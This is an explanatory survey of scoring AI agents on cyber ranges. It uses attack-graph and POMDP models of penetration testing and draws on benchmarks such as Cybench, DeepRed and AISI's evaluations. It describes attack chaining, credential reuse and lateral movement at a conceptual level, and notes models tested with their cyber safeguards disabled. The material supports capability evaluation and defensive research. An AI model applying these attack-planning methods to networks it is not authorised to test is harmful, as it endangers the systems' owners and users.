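# Scoring AI agents on network attack ranges with attack-graph and POMDP models of penetration testing

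## What a score on a simulated network is meant to measure

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. Specialists have carried out these tests for more than four decades, and since the late 1990s researchers have modelled them mathematically, at first as a search through a map of possible attacks and, since 2011, as planning by an attacker who sees only part of the network. More recently, AI companies, universities and government institutes have begun to let language models attack simulated company networks and to grade how far they get. The graders use much the same measures as the older models: machines taken over, vulnerabilities reached, steps used and cost incurred. These measures suit a network or a plan, but it is less clear that they suit a language model, whose view of the network and goal can both differ from a human tester's.

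### A test on a small company network

Suppose a firm with thirty employees has a public web server and, behind a firewall, an office network with staff laptops, a file server and a payroll database. The firm hires a tester, and they agree that she has a week to try to read the payroll records and may attack anything the firm owns.

She first finds out which machines respond to connections from outside the network and what software they run. Only the web server responds, and it runs an old contact-form program with a known flaw. A flaw or misconfiguration that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and an action that uses one to gain access or control is called an exploit. Her exploit works, so she can now run commands on the web server, but only from an account with few privileges. That account is her foothold, the first machine or account an attacker controls inside a network.

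The web server holds no salaries, but it can reach the office network, which her own laptop could not. She finds a password that an administrator left in a backup script. The administrator used the same password on the file server, so she gets in there too, a step testers call lateral movement. On the file server she finds the login for the payroll database. She then writes a report that lists the old form program, the exposed password and its reuse, with a fix for each.

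According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. Testers return from the attack phase to the discovery phase because each new machine lets them see things they couldn't reach before. NIST also distinguishes outsider tests, in which the tester gets little more than a range of addresses, from insider tests, in which the tester starts behind the firewall with some access. The firm above bought an outsider test. In an insider test, the tester would not have needed the contact form and would have finished in less than the week.

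### The same work on a cyber range

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines built for practising and measuring attacks. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that a conventional range changes only in response to the participant. No defender reacts, and the exercise amounts to "a puzzle with a fixed solution".

Ranges grew in importance because the older kind of test, the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), was too narrow. A CTF is a self-contained puzzle in which the solver breaks into something to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used both. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI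 therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

A reference path is a route that a range's designers planned and use to score runs. Each listed point on it that earns credit is a scored step. A scored step can take many actions to reach. In the payroll test, for example, the tester might type fifty commands before reaching a step such as "obtain the file server password".

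An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing commands and reading their results. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a set of 40 CTF tasks, write the loop out in three lines:

- Act: r_t, a_t = Act(m_t). From its memory m_t the model produces a response r_t, which contains an action a_t, typically one command.
- Execute: s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t). The command changes the state of the machines from s_{t−1} to s_t and prints some text, the observation o_t.
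- Update: m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t). The response and the printed text go into memory for the next turn.

The agent never sees the network's true state s. It knows only the text that is still in its memory or that it can fetch again, and the Cybench agent's memory held only the opening prompt and the last three responses and observations. A human tester can keep notes and sketch the network on her own, but an agent depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same harness, with a terminal on an attacking machine that kept its files throughout a run. The models rarely saved intermediate results there, and they redid many steps. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that the same models might have done better with another harness, so the score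 measures the model and the harness together.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure how far a tester got. If one tester attempting the payroll job never gets past the contact form, and another reaches the file server but runs out of time, both get the same failing score.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues built DeepRed, a benchmark of ten fairly easy CTF machines for AI agents. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of them. They therefore broke each challenge into checkpoints taken from a published solution, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or getting a first shell, and counted how many each run completed. Average scores then ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 35% for the strongest. Four models scored between 20% and 22%, with overlapping ranges over three runs per challenge, so the checkpoints separated the strongest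 models from the weakest but could not reliably rank those in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues introduced partial credit in 2024 for the same reason, since many Cybench tasks were too hard for the models of the time. They split a task into a series of questions. In their worked example, an agent named the wrong file as the location of a vulnerability but answered the other four questions correctly and captured the flag, so it scored 4/5 on the questions and 1 on the task. The questions also steer the agent towards what to look for next, so it receives help along with the credit. DeepRed gives no such help because it awards its checkpoints from the log after the run is over.

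On a network, the natural unit of partial credit can be a whole machine. The benchmark in *RangeFactory* (2026) has a chain of three vulnerable machines, each with a private objective. An agent that gets only the first objective scores a one-hop success, one that also gets the second scores two hops, and one that gets all three completes the attack end-to-end. A single run therefore gives a result at each depth. Such counts are useful for diagnosis as well as for statistics. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluation should show which parts of an attack an agent can and cannot perform, which a single success rate cannot do.

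AISI's April 2026 results on The Last Ones show what partial credit adds when a few runs succeed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, finished it in none of 10. If the two models were equally able and three of the twenty runs succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's by chance about one time in ten, so the pass counts alone are weak evidence of a difference in ability. The step counts are more informative. Mythos Preview completed a mean of 22 of the 32 scored steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would give Opus 4.6 the same zero as a model that never left its starting point. But the step means also partly reflect the finished runs. Those three runs contribute 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, and its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, so most of its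 lead over Opus 4.6 came from the runs that finished.

Partial credit can distinguish between agents that all fail to finish, but when every run reaches the end, every run also collects every step and the scores bunch together at the top. This happened to Cybench within two years. In 2024 the best models could solve, unaided, only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. By April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it ran, ten times out of ten, and judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". AISI had the same problem with its own suite of short tasks, which it uses to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the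 fragments of text that models read and write), success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap, although it understates what the models can do, so that they can still be compared.

By December 2026, models had reached the ceiling on ranges too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, so its success rate on that range cannot rise further.

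### Three objects of measurement

In the payroll test, the firm used a tester to examine its network. If she reads the salaries on the first morning, the firm learns that its network is weak. According to NIST, a penetration test can determine how sophisticated an attacker would need to be to succeed. On a cyber range, the designers already know the network because they built it, and they are testing the attacker. The record of the run looks the same in both cases, so a reader has to establish whether it was meant to measure the network or the attacker.

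The score might describe how weak the network is, meaning how many ways lead to the payroll database, how long they are and how hard each part is. None of that depends on who is attacking. Researchers built attack graphs to assess this kind of weakness. An attack graph maps how single attack actions, each with preconditions and effects, can follow one another. An attack path is one sequence of actions through the graph from the start to a goal. Schwartz (2018) notes in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* that the method needs complete knowledge of the network's layout and of every machine's configuration, which a defender can have but an outside attacker does not.

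The record might instead show how good the plan was, given what the tester knew at the time. If the contact-form exploit fails half the time for reasons she cannot see, trying it first may still be the right choice, in which case a failed run doesn't mean she planned badly. Planning models address this question. One is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models how to choose actions when the true state is hidden.

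AI developers and governments mostly want a range to measure the attacker's capability, meaning what the agent could do on networks in general, including ones nobody has tested. Neither attack graphs nor planning models were designed to measure this. An evaluator who reports that an agent completed 22 of 32 steps is using an attack path, which is a way of describing a network, to measure the attacker.

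A score reflects both the attacker's capability and the network's weakness. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, their attacking agent took all five flags on one commercial practice network, 52% of the flags on another with 15 machines, and 41% across eight scenarios on a research platform. On two of those research networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the same agent's capture rate fell from 100% to zero when the researchers added AI defenders in their most effective arrangement. AISI accordingly limited its April conclusion to saying that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access. AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because its ranges had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

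Plan quality also differs from capability. A planning model treats an exploit as a ready-made action with some chance of success, while an agent on a range has to type the command, read the error message and try again, and sometimes write the exploit itself. An agent can therefore fail because it executes a good plan badly, or because it plans badly even though it executes well. In DeepRed, bad planning was the more common fault. Most models could use the tools, but some repeated the same failing commands, started over several times, or looked for the flag without first seeking the privileges needed to read it. Most progress came in the first 20 of the 60 steps allowed. Those models had real planning faults for a score to detect, at least on single machines, but the same may not be true of the much stronger agents of late 2026.

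### What a scorer has to decide

Turning the log of a run into a score requires six choices, all of which arise in the payroll test. They are easiest to consider in order, because we must decide which routes count as progress before we can decide what counts as evidence of it.

1. Which routes count. The tester might have entered through the office wireless network and never touched the web server. A reference path that starts with the contact form would give her no credit for the first half of her work.
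2. How to price ignorance and cost. An afternoon spent scanning laptops that led nowhere looks like waste to someone with the full map. To someone without it, the same afternoon may have been well spent.
3. What evidence earns credit. A line in her notes that claims access to the file server is weaker proof than a file copied from it.
4. What the evaluator tells the agent. It may get an address and nothing else, or also a map of the network, or also a list of the vulnerabilities on it. Both *AgentCyberRange* and *RangeFactory* define three such levels of help.
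5. What the goal is. A tester who goes straight to the payroll records has done what the firm asked, and may have walked past ten other weaknesses that a different brief would have paid her to find.
6. How large the budget is, meaning the limit on actions, tokens, time or money in one run. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still gaining steps when it reached the limit.

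## Listing the possible attacks: attack graphs and the measures read from them

An evaluator must know what routes exist before deciding which ones count as progress. An attack graph shows these routes by joining single actions, each written as preconditions (what must be true before it can work) and effects (what is true afterwards). In the payroll test, logging in to the file server has three preconditions: the tester must control the web server, the web server must be able to reach the file server, and the tester must have the administrator's password. The effect is that she also controls the file server.

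Two actions can be chained when the effect of one meets a precondition of the other. Reading the backup script gives her the password she needs to log in to the file server, and that login lets her run the search that turns up the database login. A program with a library of such actions and a description of the network can therefore put together attacks that nobody wrote out in full. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, contrasts this with attack trees, in which a person writes out the attacks and their parts by hand. The computer can then calculate costs and probabilities over the tree, but it cannot find a combination that the tree's author did not foresee.

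### From attack templates to permanent gains

The first attack graphs came from Sandia National Laboratories. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, wanted to improve on scanners that listed the flaws on each machine without showing how an attacker could combine them. They credit the basic idea of attack graphs to a colleague, Fred Cohen. Each node in their graph is a stage of an attack, defined by the machines the attacker has reached, his privileges on them, and what he has changed so far. Each edge is a single action. A program builds the graph from templates of known attacks, a file that describes the network, and a profile of the attacker's skill and tools. Because the graph assumes a particular attacker, a better-equipped one would have a different graph.

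Each edge has a weight, which is either a cost to the attacker or a probability of success. With costs, the weight of a path is the sum of its edges, and a shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the attack with the lowest total cost. Probabilities multiply, so the program replaces each probability p with −log p, and the path with the smallest sum is the one most likely to succeed, provided the steps are independent. That path may not have the fewest steps. Three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together about 51% of the time, whereas two steps at 90% and 40% succeed together only 36% of the time.

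Swiler and Phillips expected the weights to come from expert opinion, attack statistics and experiments. Some were plainly guesses, such as the 0.9 chance in their worked example that a person opens and runs an email attachment. They advised looking at all paths within some margin of the best, rather than only the best path, because the weights were so rough.

Sheyner and colleagues made the graph exhaustive in 2002. Their paper, which appears again in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), defines an attack graph as G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ lists which state can follow which, S₀ holds the initial states, and Sₛ holds the states in which the intruder has reached the goal. Each state describes the whole situation, including the intruder's privileges on every machine. An attack is any sequence of transitions from a state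 in S₀ to one in Sₛ. To generate the graph, the team took a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a bad state, and adapted it to return every way the bad state can arise instead of the usual single example.

These graphs grow quickly. On a network with two target machines and four kinds of attack action, the tool found 101 reachable states and ran in about five seconds. When the team added two machines, four more actions and some further vulnerabilities and firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. The growth is so fast because a full state graph needs a node for every set of machines the attacker could hold. If an attacker can take ten machines in any order, there are 1,024 such sets, and more than three million paths lead from holding none of the machines to holding all ten.

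Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided this growth, also in 2002, by assuming that an attacker never loses anything once gained, so taking machine A can never prevent the attacker from taking machine B. The program then records each gain only once, together with the actions that lead to it, and ten machines need ten nodes instead of 1,024. Hoffmann notes that AI planning researchers already used the same simplification and that Ammann's team had reinvented part of a known planning algorithm. Many later authors adopted the simplification, including Ou and colleagues, who generated their graphs by logical inference. The 2013 survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes logical attack graphs whose size grows only polynomially with the number of network components.

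A graph that treats every gain as permanent can't represent an action that backfires. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an exploit that works half the time, does nothing 49% of the time and crashes the target 1% of the time. AI agents do lose access they have gained. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of a coding agent called OpenHands against a network built for a military cyber exercise. The agent broke in on every run, but its sessions on the machines it had entered died eight times across the three runs, and each time it repeated the same exploit to get back in. The graph would show the agent keeping its access throughout.

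### Why one goal makes a shortest-path problem

Core Security, a penetration-testing company, has used attack planning commercially since 2010 in its tool Core IMPACT. Hoffmann advised the company, and the tool runs a variant of his planning program. A typical action in its model is an exploit that takes the attacker from a machine he controls to a connected machine, provided the target runs the right service on the right version of the operating system. The action also adds a fixed amount to a running total called "time", though the amount reflects both how long the exploit takes and how often it tends to fail.

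Hoffmann lists five simplifying assumptions behind the model:

- (i) Known network graph: there is no uncertainty about which machines connect to which.
- (ii) Known host configurations: there is no uncertainty about what each machine runs.
- (iii) Static network: no action changes the connections or the configurations.
- (iv) Monotonic actions: the attacker can gain assets but never lose them.
- (v) Actions are hops: every action starts from one machine the attacker controls and gives him one new machine.

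An outside attacker doesn't have the network map or the machines' configurations, and even Core IMPACT has to scan the network first and pick a plausible configuration for each machine. Hoffmann considers the assumption that the network is static much milder. If an attacker changes settings to gain higher privileges on a machine, the modeller can represent that machine as two, one for each level of access.

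With one goal machine, these assumptions reduce planning to finding a path. The connections and configurations never change, so the program can check them all at the start and discard every exploit that could not work. Each remaining exploit then requires only control of its source machine, and its only effect is to give control of its target. The resulting graph has a node for each machine and an edge for each remaining exploit, weighted by the exploit's cost. Any successful plan must contain a chain of edges from the start to the goal, and actions outside that chain only add cost. The lowest-cost plan is therefore the lowest-cost path, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds.

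The problem is harder with several goals because the paths to them can share early hops. The minimum-weight plan is then a branching tree, called a Steiner tree, and finding it becomes intractable as the number of goals grows.

Hoffmann calls optimality in such a crude model relevant but unreliable, and Core Security asks the planner for several attacks so that a person can review them. If the planner finds no attack, that does not prove the network is safe, because the model leaves so much out.

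### The measures on a small network

A graph like this gives four simple measures. Here, s is the start, g is the goal, and H is the set of machines the attacker holds, including s.

- Machines taken is the number of machines in H, leaving out the start. A count of vulnerabilities reached works the same way.
- Actions on the shortest path is the smallest number of hops from s to g.
- The cheapest path is the one from s to g with the lowest total cost.
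- Distance left is the smallest distance from any machine in H to g, in hops or in cost: min d(h, g) over all h in H. At the start it equals the whole shortest or cheapest path, and at the goal it is zero.

The shortest and lowest-weight paths are properties of the network, so a grader can use them only as a standard to compare a run against. The number of machines taken and the distance left to the goal change as the attacker moves. Speicher and colleagues point out that planning programs already estimate this distance to decide where to search next.

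Suppose a network has two routes to a goal machine D. Route one runs from the start through A and B to D, and each hop has a weight of 10. Route two runs from the start to C, with a weight of 10, and then to D, with a weight of 25. Route two has fewer hops (2 against 3), but route one has a lower total weight (30 against 35). Agent X compromises A and B and gets no further. Agent Y compromises C and D.

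| | Agent X (took A, B) | Agent Y (took C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines taken | 2 | 2 |
| Cost paid | 20 | 35 |
| Hops left to D | 1 | 0 |
| Cost left to D | 10 | 0 |
| Reached the goal | No | Yes |

The agents tie on machines taken, although only Y completed the test's task. The remaining distance distinguishes them, but such a comparison can depend on whether distance is measured in hops or cost. An agent that has taken only A still has two hops left, the same as at the start, because the route through C was already two hops long, but its remaining cost has fallen from 30 to 20. An agent that has taken only C has one hop left at a cost of 25, so it is ahead of the agent at A in hops but behind in cost.

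Small errors in the weights can also change the ranking of routes. If the true weight of the last hop of route two were 19 instead of 25, route two would be both shorter and lower in total weight. With a margin of 5, the near-optimal set that Swiler and Phillips recommended contains both routes, which seems a fairer description of this network than either route alone. The ranking also depends on the goal. If the goal had been to take both C and D, the plan with the lowest total weight would be route two at 35, because taking D by route one and then adding C would bring the total to 40.

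Counting machines can mislead much more on a real network. Tung and colleagues compared attack scenarios from CIDeX 2025, the exercise for which their test network was built. Of the two scenarios written by human experts, "Crime" compromised 28 machines and "APT" (advanced persistent threat, a patient and well-resourced intruder) compromised 11. But the longest chain of hops from the first foothold was one hop in the Crime scenario and four in the APT scenario. The Crime attackers gained administrator rights over the Windows domain and from there spread to many machines at once. The assumption that every action takes exactly one machine fails here, and a score based on machines taken would count each machine as a separate achievement.

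### What the published metrics were made to judge

*Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis*, a 2020 review, covers measures like these, most of which describe the whole set of paths through a network. It defines the length of the shortest path (2 hops on the toy network), the number of paths (2), the mean path length (2.5 hops) and the standard deviation of path lengths (0.5 hops). It also covers metrics that ignore paths, such as "weakest adversary", which rates a network by its weakest part.

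All the uses that researchers give for these metrics are defensive. An administrator can use the standard deviation to find unusually short paths, those two standard deviations below the mean, and then monitor and patch them. *SPEAR* (2025) uses the number of attacks on the shortest path to measure how hard a configuration is to attack. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) treats the network with the shortest path as less secure, and suggests patching the flaws along that path first. It also acknowledges that the metric can be too coarse, since an attacker's skill or tools may lead him to choose a different path.

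Sheyner and colleagues used probabilities to compare two defences. In their example, an intruder had a 0.2 chance of reaching the goal undetected. An extra sensor on the connection between the two target machines cut that to 0.025, while a sensor on the goal machine itself cut it only to 0.16. The team had assigned the detection probabilities arbitrarily, so the figures illustrate the method but are little evidence of how well real sensors work.

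Network security metrics can contradict one another. Adding a six-hop route to the toy network raises the number of paths from 2 to 3, which suggests a weaker network, but it also raises the mean path length from 2.5 to about 3.7, which suggests a stronger one. The shortest path doesn't change. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) acknowledges that all three metrics have shortcomings.

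There was also little evidence that the metrics track real break-ins. In the doctoral dissertation *Characterizing and aggregating attack graph-based security metric*, Idika wrote that researchers had proposed many such metrics without analysing how they respond to security incidents. Idika then examined how the metrics change as vulnerabilities are added to a modelled network. This is a sensible check for a defender, who wants the metric to change when the network gets weaker, but it does not show that an attacker with a higher number is more capable.

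### How finely to draw the graph

Any count of nodes or hops also depends on how finely the attack is divided into steps. Swiler and Phillips suggested collapsing a common series of actions, such as those that turn an ordinary user into an administrator, into a single edge that the user could expand. The collapsed and expanded graphs are both correct but give different scores.

On the toy network, suppose the designer redraws the hop from B to D as three actions: find a password, log in and raise privileges. The attack is the same, but route one now has five actions, so agent X has completed two out of five instead of two out of three, and has three left instead of one. The remaining cost is less sensitive to this change. If the costs of the three new edges add up to the old edge's cost of 10, X still has a cost of 10 left.

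People and language models draw different graphs of the same attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave five language models the logs of five security exercises and compared their graphs with an expert's. In one exercise the expert used nine nodes and the models used between four and eight. In another the expert used ten, and four of the five models used 12 or 13. In the longest exercise the expert marked two nodes as vulnerable, and two of the models marked four. One of those two models was Claude Sonnet 4, and the team judged that some of the nodes it marked were parts of the exercise report, not vulnerabilities. An evaluator who counted vulnerabilities reached could therefore give the same log a score of 2 or 4, depending on who drew the graph.

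Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the models identified 70% to 90% of the experts' key nodes. They have an interest in that result, since most of them work at Alias Robotics, whose own model, alias0, was one of the five. The models' graphs were also similar in size to the experts' partly because the software limits the number of nodes according to the length of the log. For the exercise in which the expert used ten nodes, the log had 118 messages, and the stated percentages put the limit between 7 and 14. Each exercise had only one expert graph, so the comparison can't show how closely two experts would have agreed. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes about what is vulnerable. But the right number of nodes is a convention, so someone would still have to choose it for a stronger model.

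These graphs, drawn from a log, contain what one agent did, often including its dead ends, whereas Swiler and Phillips's graphs, drawn from the network, contain what any attacker of the assumed kind could do. The edge weights also differ. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compute theirs from the messages, tokens and money used between one node and the next vulnerable one, so an agent that takes detours gives the same hop a different weight from an agent that goes straight there.

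### Finding the actions with language models

Older tools need someone to supply the list of actions. MulVAL, a logic-based tool from Ou and colleagues, generates graphs from existing vulnerability data but does not check that the exploits work. Tung and colleagues at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre built AEGIS, which instead uses language models to find and test the actions.

AEGIS starts with administrator access to every machine, which gives it the full knowledge that the older graphs also require. Scripts record what software each machine runs and which machines can reach which. Language models then search public sources for exploits that fit the software, and suggest misconfigurations and ways to trick users. An agent tries each candidate separately on its target. To prove success, it must create a file in a set location on that machine. AEGIS checks for the file through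 its own administrator access because language models' own reports of success are unreliable.

The exploits that pass become the actions of an attack graph. Each is a tuple (exec, conn, result, p), where exec is the access the exploit requires, conn is the network connection it requires, result is the access it gives, and p is a confidence between 0 and 1. This is the old scheme of preconditions, effects and weights, but the weights come from trying each exploit instead of from expert opinion. Like the old scheme, it assumes that attackers never lose access they have gained and that a failed exploit changes nothing.

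AEGIS then searches for a path to the goal by actually running the exploits. Each takes 10 to 20 minutes, so trying every order would take far too long. AEGIS instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly tries the branches that look best so far but sometimes tries others. If an exploit fails, AEGIS does not retry it from the same state but may try it from a different one.

On the 46 machines of the CIDeX network, AEGIS generated several working paths, one of which reached the machine that controls the Windows domain. Tung and colleagues say that this took days, whereas experts had needed up to 30 person-months to write two paths for the exercise. The defenders who took part rated the scenarios without knowing which were machine-made. In 75 usable responses, the AEGIS and human scenarios were rated equivalent on perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge, with differences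 below 0.05 standard deviations on each. These ratings support using the paths for training, but they are not evidence that AEGIS found every route through the network.

The AEGIS graph clearly did not include every route through the network. The two AEGIS scenarios compromised three and four machines and relied heavily on published exploits. The human Crime scenario compromised 28 machines without using any catalogued software vulnerabilities. It relied on the way Windows domains manage accounts and permissions, and AEGIS has no procedure for finding attacks of that kind. AEGIS used Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025. A current model might find more of the published exploits, but Tung and colleagues say that these other techniques would need a different workflow. A scorer who treated the AEGIS graph as complete could not have placed the Crime attack on it.

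## Pricing actions when the attacker cannot see the whole network

Attack graphs assume that someone knows what every machine is running, but even Core Security's planning tool has to guess this from scans. According to *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented at a workshop in 2011), the tool can keep track of which machines connect to which, but not what each one runs, because users install and update their own software.

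Scanning everything first takes time and generates network traffic, and it still leaves some uncertainty. Sarraute and colleagues wanted a planner that would scan only where the result was worth the time and traffic, so they had to assign a cost to every action, including those that gain no access. A scorer needs the same costs to judge whether an agent's scanning was wasted.

### The parts of the model

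A POMDP has seven parts. In a penetration test they are:

- S, the states. A state records which machines the attacker controls, which others she can reach, and what software those others run. One extra state means that the attack is over.
- A, the actions. These are scans, exploits and giving up.
- Ω, the observations, such as "port open" or "exploit failed".
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function. It gives the probability that action a takes the network from state s to state s′.
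- O(s′, a, o), the observation function. It gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.
- r, the reward, a positive or negative number for each action and its result.
- b₀, the initial belief. A belief is the set of probabilities that an attacker assigns to the possible hidden states of the network, and b₀ is her belief before the first action.

The solution is a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what the attacker has done and observed so far. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Researchers still set the problem up this way, as in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), and simulators for training automated attackers build on the same parts.

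In this model every probability in T and O is either 0 or 1. An exploit works if the target has the right configuration and fails if it doesn't, and a scan of the same machine always returns the same result. All of the uncertainty is in the belief. Some earlier planners instead gave each exploit its own chance of success, drawn anew on every attempt, which made it reasonable to retry one that had failed. Here a retry is pointless because the same hidden configuration would make the exploit fail again.

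### How the belief changes

After taking action a and observing o, the attacker replaces her old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s. The sum covers all the ways the network could have reached s′, each weighted by the probability of its starting state. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then removes the states that would not have produced the observation. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of observing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

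Sarraute and colleagues give an example with one machine and eight equally likely configurations. The machine runs either Windows 2003 or Windows XP. On either system, a certain port may be closed, open with no file-sharing service, open with a file-sharing service that is not vulnerable, or open with one that is. Suppose a scan reports Windows XP. The scan doesn't change the machine, so the sum for each configuration is just its old probability, 1/8. O is 1 for the four XP configurations and 0 for the others, and the overall chance of this report was 1/2. Each XP configuration therefore now has probability (1 × 1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4.

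The table shows what each possible first observation would do to the belief.

| First observation | Configurations still possible | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1/8 |
| System scan reports Windows XP | 4 | 1/4 |
| Port scan finds the port open | 6 | 1/6 |
| Port scan finds the port closed | 2 | 1/2 |
| Exploit for one flawed configuration fails | 7 | 1/7 |

The failed exploit in the last row works like a scan. It gains no access, but it rules out one configuration.

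A grader can use the formula to work out what an attacker should have concluded from the observations in a log, whether or not a language model does this arithmetic itself. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which applies the same formula to defensive security reviews, calls it a modelling language and does not claim that a language model carries out exact Bayesian updates.

### What a scan is worth

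The reward for an action has three terms:

reward = value of the machine taken − time cost − detection cost

The first term is zero unless the action is an exploit that succeeds. Sarraute and colleagues keep the penalties for time and detection risk separate because a quick exploit can also be conspicuous.

A scan never takes a machine, so its own reward is always negative. It can raise the total reward only by making later actions subtract less or more likely to work. Suppose the machine in the example is worth 100 and each exploit subtracts 10 from the reward. The attacker has one exploit for the flawed service on Windows 2003 and another for the flawed service on Windows XP. Without a scan, she tries one and then, if it fails, the other. She takes the machine in two of the eight configurations, which is worth 25 on average. The first exploit always subtracts 10. She needs the second seven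 times out of eight, which subtracts another 8.75 on average. Her expected reward is 25 − 10 − 8.75 = 6.25.

If she knew the Windows version, she would need only the matching exploit. She would take the machine just as often but with a single attempt, so her expected reward would be 25 − 10 = 15. The system scan is therefore worth running if it costs less than 8.75. If it costs 5 she should run it, and if it costs 10 she should guess.

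Sarraute and colleagues computed policies that make this kind of choice. In one case the attacker had four exploits, two of which used the same port, and Windows was the target's most likely operating system. The best policy was to check that port first and, if it was open, launch the Windows exploit without identifying the operating system, because knowing it would not have helped enough to justify the scan. Scoring against a reference path that included "identify the operating system" as a step would wrongly penalize this attacker for skipping the scan.

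The attacker needs an action for giving up so that it can avoid further losses. Giving up earns zero reward and ends the attack, so it is the best choice when every other action has a negative expected value.

### Two exploits that fail for the same reason

The 2012 paper *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, by Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, gives an example in which the attacker is right to stop. Exploits A and B attack different programs on the same machine, but both fail if a certain operating system protection is on. At the last test, 30 days earlier, the protection was off and both programs were vulnerable. Based on how often people update their software, the paper's model now estimates a more than 70% chance that the protection is on. Taking control of the machine earns a reward of 100, each action subtracts 10, and there is no penalty for detection.

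Suppose a scan has shown that the program that A attacks is installed. B then has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = +10. But if the attacker tries A first and it fails, the protection is probably on, and it would also stop B. B's chance of working drops to about 5%, and its value to 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5. The best policy is then to give up, which in practice means switching to another attack that the protection doesn't block.

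The paper doesn't give A's chance of success, so this example assumes it is 20%, the same as B's. Of 100 machines that fit what the attacker has seen, A works on 20, B works on 20, and both work on 16. Once A has failed, 80 machines remain possible and B works on only four of them, so B's chance of success drops from 20% to 5%.

With these figures we can compare an attacker who stops after A fails with one who goes on to try B.

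| | Stops after A fails | Goes on to B |
|---|---|---|
| Machines taken in 100 runs | 20 | 24 |
| Average cost per run | 10 | 18 |
| Average reward per run | 10 | 6 |

Counting machines taken ranks the second attacker higher, although her policy is worse at these prices. The count gives the first attacker no credit for learning from A's failure or for stopping. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the general point that intermediate measures can help with diagnosis, but maximising them need not serve the final objective.

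The reward from a single run isn't a reliable guide to the quality of the decision either. In four of the 80 runs where A fails, the second attacker gets lucky with B, takes the machine and finishes with a reward of 80, while the first attacker finishes with −10. To judge the decision, a grader has to average over all the configurations the attacker could not tell apart, and one log records only one of them.

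Whether to stop also depends on the cost of the action and the value of the machine. At a 5% chance, B is worth trying if it costs less than 5, or if the machine is worth more than 200. AISI's ranges did not penalize setting off alarms, so an agent there with most of its tokens left would have little reason to stop. An evaluator who wants to reward restraint has to assign costs to actions and tell the agent what they are.

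Studies of AI agents have begun to examine failed runs in this kind of detail. Li (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, traced the causes of failure within single runs on 20 exploitation tasks. The POMDP also penalises some of the common faults. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found that looping persisted across different agent designs, and in the model, repeating an exploit on an unchanged machine adds cost with no benefit. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analysed 200 failed runs and found agents that committed to one attack path before exploring enough, and so missed easier ones. In the model, this corresponds to skipping scans whose benefit would have exceeded their cost.

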